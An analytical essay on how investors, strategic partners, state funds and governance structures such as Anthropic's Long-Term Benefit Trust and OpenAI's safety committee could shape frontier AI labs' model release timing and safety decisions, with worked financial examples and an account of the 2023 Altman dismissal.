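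xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its funding is closer to that of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs, whose parent companies pay for them out of profits and borrowing. In June 2026, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A parent company can fund a lab without persuading investors to back that lab in particular.

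### Mistral and the newer labs

Mistral, a French lab, started with venture money. Lightspeed led its €105 million first round in June 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a €385 million round that December, and General Catalyst led a €600 million round in 2024 that included some debt. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion round and received about 11% of the company. Its investment was almost half of the roughly €2.8 billion that Mistral had raised by then. With smaller sums from Nvidia and Bpifrance, a French state bank, strategic and state investors may have supplied more than half of the total.

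Venture firms are clearly the main investors in two American labs founded by former OpenAI leaders. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion that year, mainly from venture firms, and about $2 billion more in 2025 in a round led by Greenoaks. Rolfes lists it at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded in 2025, raised about $2 billion that year in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia invested in both labs, but no supplier provided most of the money in these rounds.

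| Type of money | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI and SpaceX | Mistral | Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft | Nvidia, Cisco | ASML, Nvidia | Nvidia |
| State | GIC, Temasek, MGX | MGX | Qatar, MGX | Bpifrance | Minor |
| Venture | Spark, Menlo, Lightspeed, Sequoia | Khosla, Thrive, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst | Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz |
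| Hedge and mutual funds | Coatue, D1, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price | D. E. Shaw, T. Rowe Price | Fidelity | Minor | Minor |
| Individuals | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried | Early donors | Musk | Schmidt | Minor |
| Parent company | None | None | SpaceX | None | None |
| Lenders | Amazon, through notes | Banks | Apollo and others | Banks | Minor |
| Public shareholders | $91.6bn | Draft filing in June 2026 | $75bn | None | None |
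| Mostly strategic or state? | Probably not | Yes, in the 2026 round | Unclear | About half | No |

### Where venture money still counts

Venture funds matter most when a lab is young, because a small sum then buys a large share and may determine whether the lab exists. FTX's stake of about 8% in Anthropic came from a round of only $580 million, while GIC paid over $4.5 billion for about 1%. This comparison somewhat overstates FTX's advantage, because later share sales would have diluted its 8%. But Anthropic's history shows that rich individuals can also fund a young lab. Venture firms led none of its fundraising until it was two years old.

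The lead investor in a funding round can also affect what everyone else pays, because it negotiates a price that the others usually accept. Investors then use the new price to value older stakes. In spring 2026, for example, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and preferred stock at $74.2 billion, based on the valuation from a round led by GIC and Coatue, according to Fortune (2026). Investors in that round bought only about 8% of the company.

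A share price set by a purely financial investor may also be more convincing than one set by a chip or cloud company, which can afford to overpay if the lab spends the money on its products. A venture fund has no such sales to make up for overpaying. Lead investors, who set the price, therefore matter more than their share of the cash suggests. But they need not be venture firms, and at Anthropic state funds and hedge funds have increasingly shared the role.

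An investment that supplies little of a lab's money can still make up a large part of a venture fund's value. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Notable Capital, a venture firm that mostly backs very young companies, put about 10% of the American part of a fund of over $1 billion into Anthropic in March 2025. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, the stake was worth about fifteen times what Notable had paid, or one and a half times the American part of the fund. Notable therefore had a strong reason to care about Anthropic's share price, though it had supplied less than a thousandth of Anthropic's money.

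Larger venture firms had more at stake. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price, and Bessemer Venture Partners about $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Bessemer's investment team had warned in an April 2024 internal memo that the firm could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets.

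Most of these gains belong to the institutions that invest in the funds. After the listing, the Menlo partner Matt Murphy described the firm's job as getting "dollars back into foundations and endowments", and said that more than five of its investors had each received over $1 billion in returns from the firm. These institutions also include pension funds and state funds. In 2023 Sanabil, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's state fund, published a list of the venture firms it backs, which included Andreessen Horowitz. Counting only direct investors therefore understates how much of the labs' money comes from states and pension savers.

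For the claim about venture incentives, though, a fund's managers usually matter more than its backers, because the managers choose the companies. Notable invested in Anthropic at a valuation of $61.5 billion, far higher than any it had invested at before, even though several of its own backers had doubts.

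## What do corporate backers and state funds ask for in return?

Cloud companies, chip companies and state funds usually have no ten-year deadline for selling their shares, so they could be more patient owners than a venture fund. But the cloud and chip companies want the lab to buy computing from them, and some will invest the full amount they promised only if the lab keeps growing. No term reported so far sets a date for releasing a model, though several could make a delay expensive.

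### Money that depends on milestones

In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, tied to what it called "certain commercial milestones".

The contracts became public in October, when Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make its $30 billion conditional on revenue targets, while Amazon's later payments depend on units of computing capacity.

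An invented example shows how a revenue target could penalise delay. Suppose a lab will receive $10 billion from an investor if its revenue reaches a yearly rate of $60 billion by the end of June. On April 1 the rate is $50 billion. Existing products add $1 billion to the rate each month, and a new model would add another $3 billion a month once released. If the lab releases the model on April 1, the rate reaches $62 billion by the deadline and the investor pays. If the lab spends April on more testing, the rate reaches only $59 billion and the investor can withhold the $10 billion. The delay would cost the lab about $250 million a month in revenue even without the target, but the target also puts the $10 billion at risk.

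If Anthropic missed the target, it would lose the $10 billion payment but keep the shares it had planned to sell, so the harm depends on the price of those shares. Google bought its first $10 billion of shares at a valuation of $350 billion, and Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. If Google could buy the rest at the April price, those shares would now be worth around three times what Google would pay, even allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since. Anthropic's other shareholders would then be better off if the company missed the target. If Google has to pay the current price, a missed target would only mean that Anthropic had to find another buyer.

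Anthropic could probably manage without a milestone payment for a while. It had $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and received about $118 billion more in November. The risk of losing such a payment would put much more pressure on a young lab with a few months of cash left.

Revenue targets can also discourage kinds of caution other than delay. A lab slightly short of its target has a reason to accept a customer it distrusts or loosen a safeguard that paying users dislike.

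Amazon's capacity units might have less effect on releases. In the weeks before its May 2026 round, Anthropic agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon, according to the announcement that GIC (2026) also published. Anthropic's release dates hardly matter if Amazon pays when it delivers chips, but if it pays when Anthropic orders or uses them, a delayed release could reduce demand for computing and postpone the money. Amazon's conditions don't seem to have held up the money so far, since it paid $10 billion in 2026, twice what it had promised to pay immediately.

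Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, the capacity units and several prices at which investors can convert their holdings into shares. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company is far above its targets or so close that a month would matter. US securities rules allow these omissions only for private information that is not material, meaning a reasonable investor would not consider it important. Anthropic has in effect judged that shareholders don't need the exact targets, which is weak evidence that missing one would not endanger the company.

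### Rent paid in notes

Broadcom, a chipmaker that helps Google design its AI chips, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Instead of cash for the quarterly lease fees, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, which are promises to pay later. The subsidiary can't use the arrangement to draw cash for anything else.

The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash either, and it is added to the debt each quarter. If $1 billion of rent stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one.

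At first this arrangement makes it easier for a lab to delay a release, since it doesn't have to find cash for the rent. Delaying becomes harder later because the debt grows whether or not the lab has a new model to sell.

Broadcom mainly wants to sell chips. Campbell and Pau of the technology publication The Information describe a related deal in which Broadcom backed a $35 billion chip order for Anthropic, and they call it a risky attempt to increase demand for Broadcom's own products. The technology site DIGIT reports that another Broadcom agreement, to supply computing capacity, depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. An ordinary lender earns only interest, even if the borrower becomes hugely valuable, so as a lender Broadcom has less reason than a venture fund to want Anthropic to take big risks. But it needs a customer whose revenue keeps growing, and a long pause in releases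 would threaten that growth.

### Investors who wanted OpenAI to restructure

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

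This is strong evidence that investors can influence a frontier lab, although they mainly wanted to end the limit on their profits. Removing that limit could still affect safety indirectly. In the earlier worked example, an investor with a capped payout preferred to wait for more testing, while an uncapped investor with the same stake preferred release.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had some power over the restructuring, because OpenAI needed them not to oppose it. In the settlement, OpenAI kept a safety committee under the non-profit with authority to halt a release. Investors' impatience may have strengthened the officials' position, since every month of negotiation brought SoftBank's deadline closer.

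Press reports in February 2026 said that the last $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI that year might depend on a stock market listing or on OpenAI reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. An AGI condition would directly reward a lab for making its models more capable. It would not necessarily reward an early public release, because a lab could in principle reach AGI with a model it hasn't released.

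Microsoft has had much broader rights over OpenAI than an ordinary shareholder would. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years and could use OpenAI's technology in its own products. Those rights did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached it. The board could therefore deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to the company's most powerful systems.

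The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in October 2025 weakened this power. An independent panel of experts would now have to confirm any claim to have reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel agreed. OpenAI therefore lost a way to keep a dangerous system from its investor. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers, though OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

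### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on documents submitted up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised much of what they found, so readers often cannot tell which partnership had which term.

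At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The FTC staff found that cloud companies used these rights to varying degrees, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a lab's daily work. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in 2024. Amazon says it has no representative on Anthropic's board or trust, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

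One term did affect the timing of releases. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers.

This kind of term can slow a lab down, since it may have to wait until its partner is ready. But it could also make a cautious release harder. A lab might want to offer a new model to a few of its own users first, watch for misuse, and only then let a cloud company sell it to thousands of businesses. Whether it could would depend on how the contract treated limited trials.

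The partnerships also gave cloud companies information and technology. One company saw weekly trends in its partner lab's revenue, and more than one could use some of a lab's core technology, sometimes commercially. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared. A lab that decides not to release a model has less control over it if an investor already has the model and the right to sell it.

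Labs also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and this pattern has continued. When Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in late 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

The arrangement makes cloud companies more patient in one respect. One said internally that it could resell or use the computing capacity it had built if its partner ran out of money, so it expected to recover at least its spending on equipment. A venture fund has no comparable protection. But this protection also means that the cloud company would lose less than other shareholders if a reckless release ruined the lab.

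### Would a strategic investor slow a lab down?

Large technology companies have valuable reputations and many customers outside AI. They also sell the labs' models under their own names, so a serious failure could damage businesses far larger than their stakes. Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. If Claude leaked a bank's data, the bank might blame Amazon as well as Anthropic. After Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI, OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

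The same sales give these companies a reason to want models sooner. A cloud company keeps a fee from each sale, rents out the computing that runs the model, and owns shares that rise in value with the lab's revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic has to pay Amazon and Google for much of its computing whether it uses it or not. A short delay in releasing a model would therefore not reduce those payments, but a cloud company that expects to sell more computing next year still needs the lab to keep growing.

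Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint board to review the safety of new models before release, but the risk to its reputation didn't stop Microsoft from bypassing the board at least once. In 2024 The New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. In this case the strategic investor was releasing its own product and had not pressed OpenAI to release one.

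Competition further complicates the investors' motives. Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. If a delay reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Google would lose about $1.3 billion on its 13.4% stake. Google would still gain overall if the delay brought its own AI business more than the combined loss from its stake and cloud fees. An investor like this might welcome a rival's caution for reasons unrelated to safety, and might use the time to release its own model first.

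Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners have conflicting interests and could give priority to their own computing needs, or to those of other AI companies they have invested in. A supplier could therefore pressure a lab by deciding who gets scarce chips, without voting any shares. Amazon and Google have accepted limits on how much of Anthropic they can own, but these do not restrict their power as suppliers. According to Fortune, a contract capped Google's stake at 15%. Amazon can convert its notes only while it owns no more than 12%. Amazon could have waived this cap for the listing but chose not to, which suggests that the cap protects Amazon at least as much as Anthropic.

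### What state funds want

GIC invests Singapore's foreign reserves and judges its results over twenty years, so it has little need for a quick sale. Its stake of about 1% in Anthropic looks like an ordinary financial investment. Two other deals, however, suggest that Gulf governments want computing power and an AI industry of their own as well as profits. Kurko (2025) reports in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that a state-owned investment group from the United Arab Emirates backed OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, and that Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi government, announced it was buying 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

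Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024, citing national security. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message that the company would approach Emirati and Qatari investors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He conceded that this would "enrich dictators", but estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and wrote that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

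Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial", so that the funds would gain no leverage over Anthropic. But he saw that a promise to invest in later rounds could give them "soft power" even without contractual rights. He also worried that Anthropic might be unable to raise the largest sums without offering more than a financial return. Weiss describes the same pressure in startups that depend on their next round, and Amodei described it before taking the money.

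In the memo, Amodei also blamed competition between labs, describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies formed ever closer ties with the region and any lab that refused was at a disadvantage. Kurko notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, while nobody from Anthropic did. By this account, Gulf money had changed what Anthropic was willing to accept before any Gulf fund had made a demand. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026.

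The memo is good evidence that a need for capital can weaken a lab's principles about whose money to take. It is much weaker evidence about safety choices, because it describes no investor asking for less testing or an earlier release. No public evidence shows that a Gulf or Singaporean fund has done so, though such a request would probably be private, and soft power might make it unnecessary. If Gulf investors do gain influence, it may first affect where a lab builds its data centres and which governments can use its most capable models, since those governments have already spent heavily on computing.

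## Can investors overrule a lab's board on safety?

In an ordinary startup, investors can often overrule the founders, because the board hires and fires the chief executive and investors tend to gain seats with each large funding round. Suppose a board has two founders, two investors and one neutral director. If the chief executive refuses to release a product, the investors need only win over the neutral director to appoint someone who will. An investor who can veto the sale of new shares could also stop the company from raising money from somebody more patient.

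Investor control of startup boards had become much rarer by 2017, but power still lay with founders, investors or both. Weiss explains that dividing control between them lets people with different attitudes to risk trust each other enough to work together. Anthropic and OpenAI instead gave much of the control to outsiders who have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to protect its mission. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call them mission guardians. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried and Reiter know of only three for-profit companies that have ever let guardians override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

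### Anthropic's board before the listing

In October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic listed, its preferred shareholders elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Ordinary shareholders elected two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect the other four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since May.

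The empty seat gave Razavi, the investors' director, more power than one vote in seven would normally carry. Suppose the Amodeis had wanted to release a model and the three trust directors had wanted to wait. Razavi would have decided the outcome. If she had sided with the trust directors, they would have won by four votes to two. If she had sided with the Amodeis, the vote would have been tied, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. No such vote is publicly known, and the trust could have prevented this problem by filling its seat.

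Razavi, the preferred shareholders' director, once had a formal advantage as well. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either the preferred director or 61% of the board. That meant five of the seven directors, so the trust's four could not have approved those decisions alone. A secret agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether any concerned safety. By October the charter no longer contained this rule. The preferred director's only remaining power in it was to approve certain issues of new shares. If she did not approve them, investors received protection against the dilution of their stakes.

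### Anthropic's board after the listing

The listing ended the preferred shareholders' right to their own director. The trust still elects four directors, while the founders and the holders of ordinary voting shares elect the other three, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes in detail the five classes of shares Anthropic now has.

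| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
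| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders could defeat a proposal to release models faster even if every outside shareholder voted for it. Selling new shares to the public cannot dilute their majority. They can also give away most of their Class A shares without losing control, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

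Outside shareholders would gain real power if the founders disagreed. When a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are divided the same way as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders in effect decide. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic or selling too many shares. Even then, shareholders could not quickly replace the board, because directors would serve three-year terms in three groups, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

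Investors would probably do no better in court. Weiss argues that being a public benefit corporation gives directors little extra protection because ordinary Delaware law already gives them wide discretion. They can spend on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will make the company more valuable in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them.

So the founders are equally well protected from investors who want to move fast and investors who want caution. If the founders came to favor an early release, only the trust's majority on the board would have enough votes to resist them.

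### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees. In October the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth place had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees elect their successors, although Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. A trustee who hopes for a job like Cuéllar's might hesitate to confront the company, though there is no evidence that Cuéllar hesitated.

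*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites the prospectus to show that trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. They advise the company and choose directors, who can replace the chief executive. Sharma adds that one of the trust's board seats needs further approval. Without that seat, the trust would have three of the seven directors, so whoever gives the approval may influence whether the trust gets its majority.

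Anthropic's lawyers designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that shareholders could change it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, and called this power "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". A 2024 critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that shareholders could use it without the trustees' consent. Outsiders could not judge how serious this was because Anthropic did not publish the trust's terms. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the terms were still undisclosed a few days before the October filing.

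Fried regards the failsafe as a strength. He told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will back off before they go too far. If he is right, investors could restrain the trust on safety without casting a vote, and outsiders would not see it happen.

But Fried spoke in June, before Anthropic disclosed the founders' special share. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, an investor who wanted to remove a cautious trust would first have to persuade people inside the company. Rijo reports that employees' special voting shares disappear if they join a competitor, so someone who leaves for another lab in protest can't keep voting at Anthropic.

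Outside shareholders can also sue to enforce the trust's terms, but few could qualify. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them for a year, and keep them until the case ends. If only Class A shares count, roughly a third of Anthropic's stock is excluded, and 10% of the rest would be worth about $100 billion at the listing price. Menlo and Lightspeed each held about a quarter of that amount. Even together, the main venture firms would only just reach the threshold, and they could not sell their shares during the case.

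### Who decides on a release at Anthropic?

Before Anthropic releases a model, its Frontier Red Team, an internal testing group, studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan for development or release is acceptable.

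Anthropic might argue that releasing a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create much of the same risk. If its decision relies heavily on that argument, the policy adds a requirement that both the board and the trust explicitly approve the risk report. This extra check is sensible because a lab under commercial pressure could use its rivals' behavior to excuse its own risky releases.

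Investors have no vote in this process. A shareholder who wanted an earlier release would have to influence Dario Amodei, the scaling officer or the directors. A board committee on safety and risk, on which Liddell and Narasimhan sat in October, helps oversee the work. But *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule in the prospectus that management must defer to the board over a dangerous model. If the directors disagreed with Amodei, their surest way to delay a product might be the drastic step of dismissing him.

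### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI used to limit investors' profits as well as their votes. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. Weiss doubts that such caps do much to restrain strategic investors, who can gain in other ways. Microsoft's cloud sales to OpenAI, for example, were outside the cap.

OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, but investors did not gain control of the board. The OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company's shares but can appoint and remove all of its directors, which Anthropic's trust cannot do at Anthropic. OpenAI's investors also have no equivalent of the failsafe.

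OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

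On paper, this is the clearest authority to stop a release at any frontier lab. Its weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they spend their time on the company's growth. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, although he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

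Fried is more skeptical. He argues that Altman chose the current board and that its members are no more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. He also expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a good price. Investors could then weaken the safety committee without outvoting it, if their reluctance to buy shares persuaded OpenAI to renegotiate the committee's powers.

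xAI has no comparable guardians. It belongs to SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, as Ya Libnan notes. Investors who disagreed with Musk about safety would struggle to overrule him, whether they wanted more of it or less.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best test of whether formal power over a frontier lab survives pressure came in November 2023. OpenAI's non-profit board then had six members: Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Investors had no seat, Microsoft had no vote, and OpenAI had warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

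On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

When the board fired Altman, the venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale had not closed, so employees could still get less for their shares, or be unable to sell them, if Thrive lowered its offer or withdrew. Over the weekend Thrive, Microsoft and other investors pushed for Altman's return, according to press reports at the time. The board held talks with Altman but on Sunday night appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

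Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted three days earlier to dismiss Altman.

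Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until the following March. Microsoft soon received its non-voting observer seat, and the sale of employees' shares went ahead.

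Investors therefore helped to reverse, within five days, a decision on which they had no vote. Microsoft probably mattered most, because its job offers made the staff's threat to leave believable. It could pay the employees and supply the computers they needed, and it already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with few employees, while the researchers continued the same work at Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

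The pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, and gave Thrive some influence over them. But many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors had barely explained their decision, so the staff might have revolted even without the sale. The pressures all occurred within the same few days, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

The dismissal also wasn't a dispute over a particular release. A law firm's review, which OpenAI announced in March 2024, concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. But Gioino reports that safety was part of the reason, and Fried says that the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly right, since a chief executive's dishonesty is a safety concern when directors rely on him for information about safety. No account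 describes investors demanding that OpenAI release something sooner.

Postponing a model would be much less disruptive than firing the chief executive. He would keep his job, the company would go on selling its existing products, and employees would have little reason to leave, so the directors might well prevail. But a chief executive who strongly opposed the delay could threaten to resign, and the board would then face a choice close to the one it faced in 2023.

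### Can guardians hold out?

Weiss uses "informal control" to mean the power that comes from supplying something a startup cannot do without, such as money, computing or knowledge. If an investor threatens to cut off funding, as in the earlier example, even conscientious guardians may give way to keep the company alive. The OpenAI directors faced a version of this choice by Monday, when holding firm could have meant losing the staff to Microsoft.

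Fried and Reiter reach a related conclusion from Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, and seven US states sold holdings worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave that company permanent rights to the brand in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also defeated their own purpose, because Altman is still in charge and the safety-minded directors have gone.

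These cases suggest that guardians lose when they make one very large demand. They are weaker evidence about guardians who use their power in smaller ways, because a successful private request for another month of testing would probably never become public. There are also very few cases, and the Ben & Jerry's directors were fighting over politics rather than a product that might injure someone.

Some of the levers Weiss describes have also weakened. Anthropic had about $249 billion in cash after its listing, and Mowshowitz puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Even if a 90-day pause cost Anthropic all its revenue for that period, the loss would be about 7% of its cash. A board in that position would not fear a threat to withhold the next investment. Anthropic also buys computing from several competing companies, so no single supplier could easily shut it down, although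 losing one of the largest would hurt.

Legal backing has also improved at OpenAI, where the directors had only their own authority to rely on in 2023. If executives or investors pressed the safety committee to allow a release today, its members could point to an agreement with a state attorney general, who can take OpenAI to court. That makes it easier to refuse, provided the attorney general is willing to enforce the agreement.

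The threat of losing staff remains the hardest pressure for a board to resist, because a lab cannot stop its researchers from leaving. Investors can make leaving easier by funding a new company or, like Microsoft, by offering jobs. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive during the crisis, both went on to found venture-backed labs, and neither lab has guardians, according to Fried and Reiter. But the same threat can restrain a reckless board, because a lab whose staff would leave over an unsafe release has a strong reason to delay it.

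Weiss also questions guardians' competence. Managers may knowingly put profit before safety, but they may also fail to notice a danger, and disinterested outsiders are not necessarily better at spotting it because they usually know less about the product than its makers do. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees would probably recognize a conflict of interest, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them that a test was inadequate. OpenAI's foundation has Kolter and Christiano, who can judge such a test for themselves, but only if the company shows them the results.

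## Does the need to raise money bring releases forward?

Investors with no vote on a release can still affect its date if the lab will soon want more of their money. A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep selling new shares. The price of those shares depends largely on how fast the lab's revenue is growing and how its newest model compares with rival models, so executives may hurry a release even if nobody asks them to.

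### Why a delay costs more just before a funding round

Suppose a lab wants to raise $10 billion from investors who value it at 20 times its annualised revenue, meaning its latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. That annualised figure is now $8 billion, and releasing a model the lab has already finished would soon add $2 billion to it.

If the lab releases the model before the round, investors value the company at $200 billion before their investment and receive 4.8% of it for $10 billion. If the lab instead raises the money during two more months of testing, investors value it at $160 billion and receive 5.9%. The extra 1.1% is worth about $2.4 billion once the model is out, while the sales lost in those two months are worth only $0.3 billion. Just after the round, the same delay would cost only the lost sales, so the round adds a cost about eight times as large.

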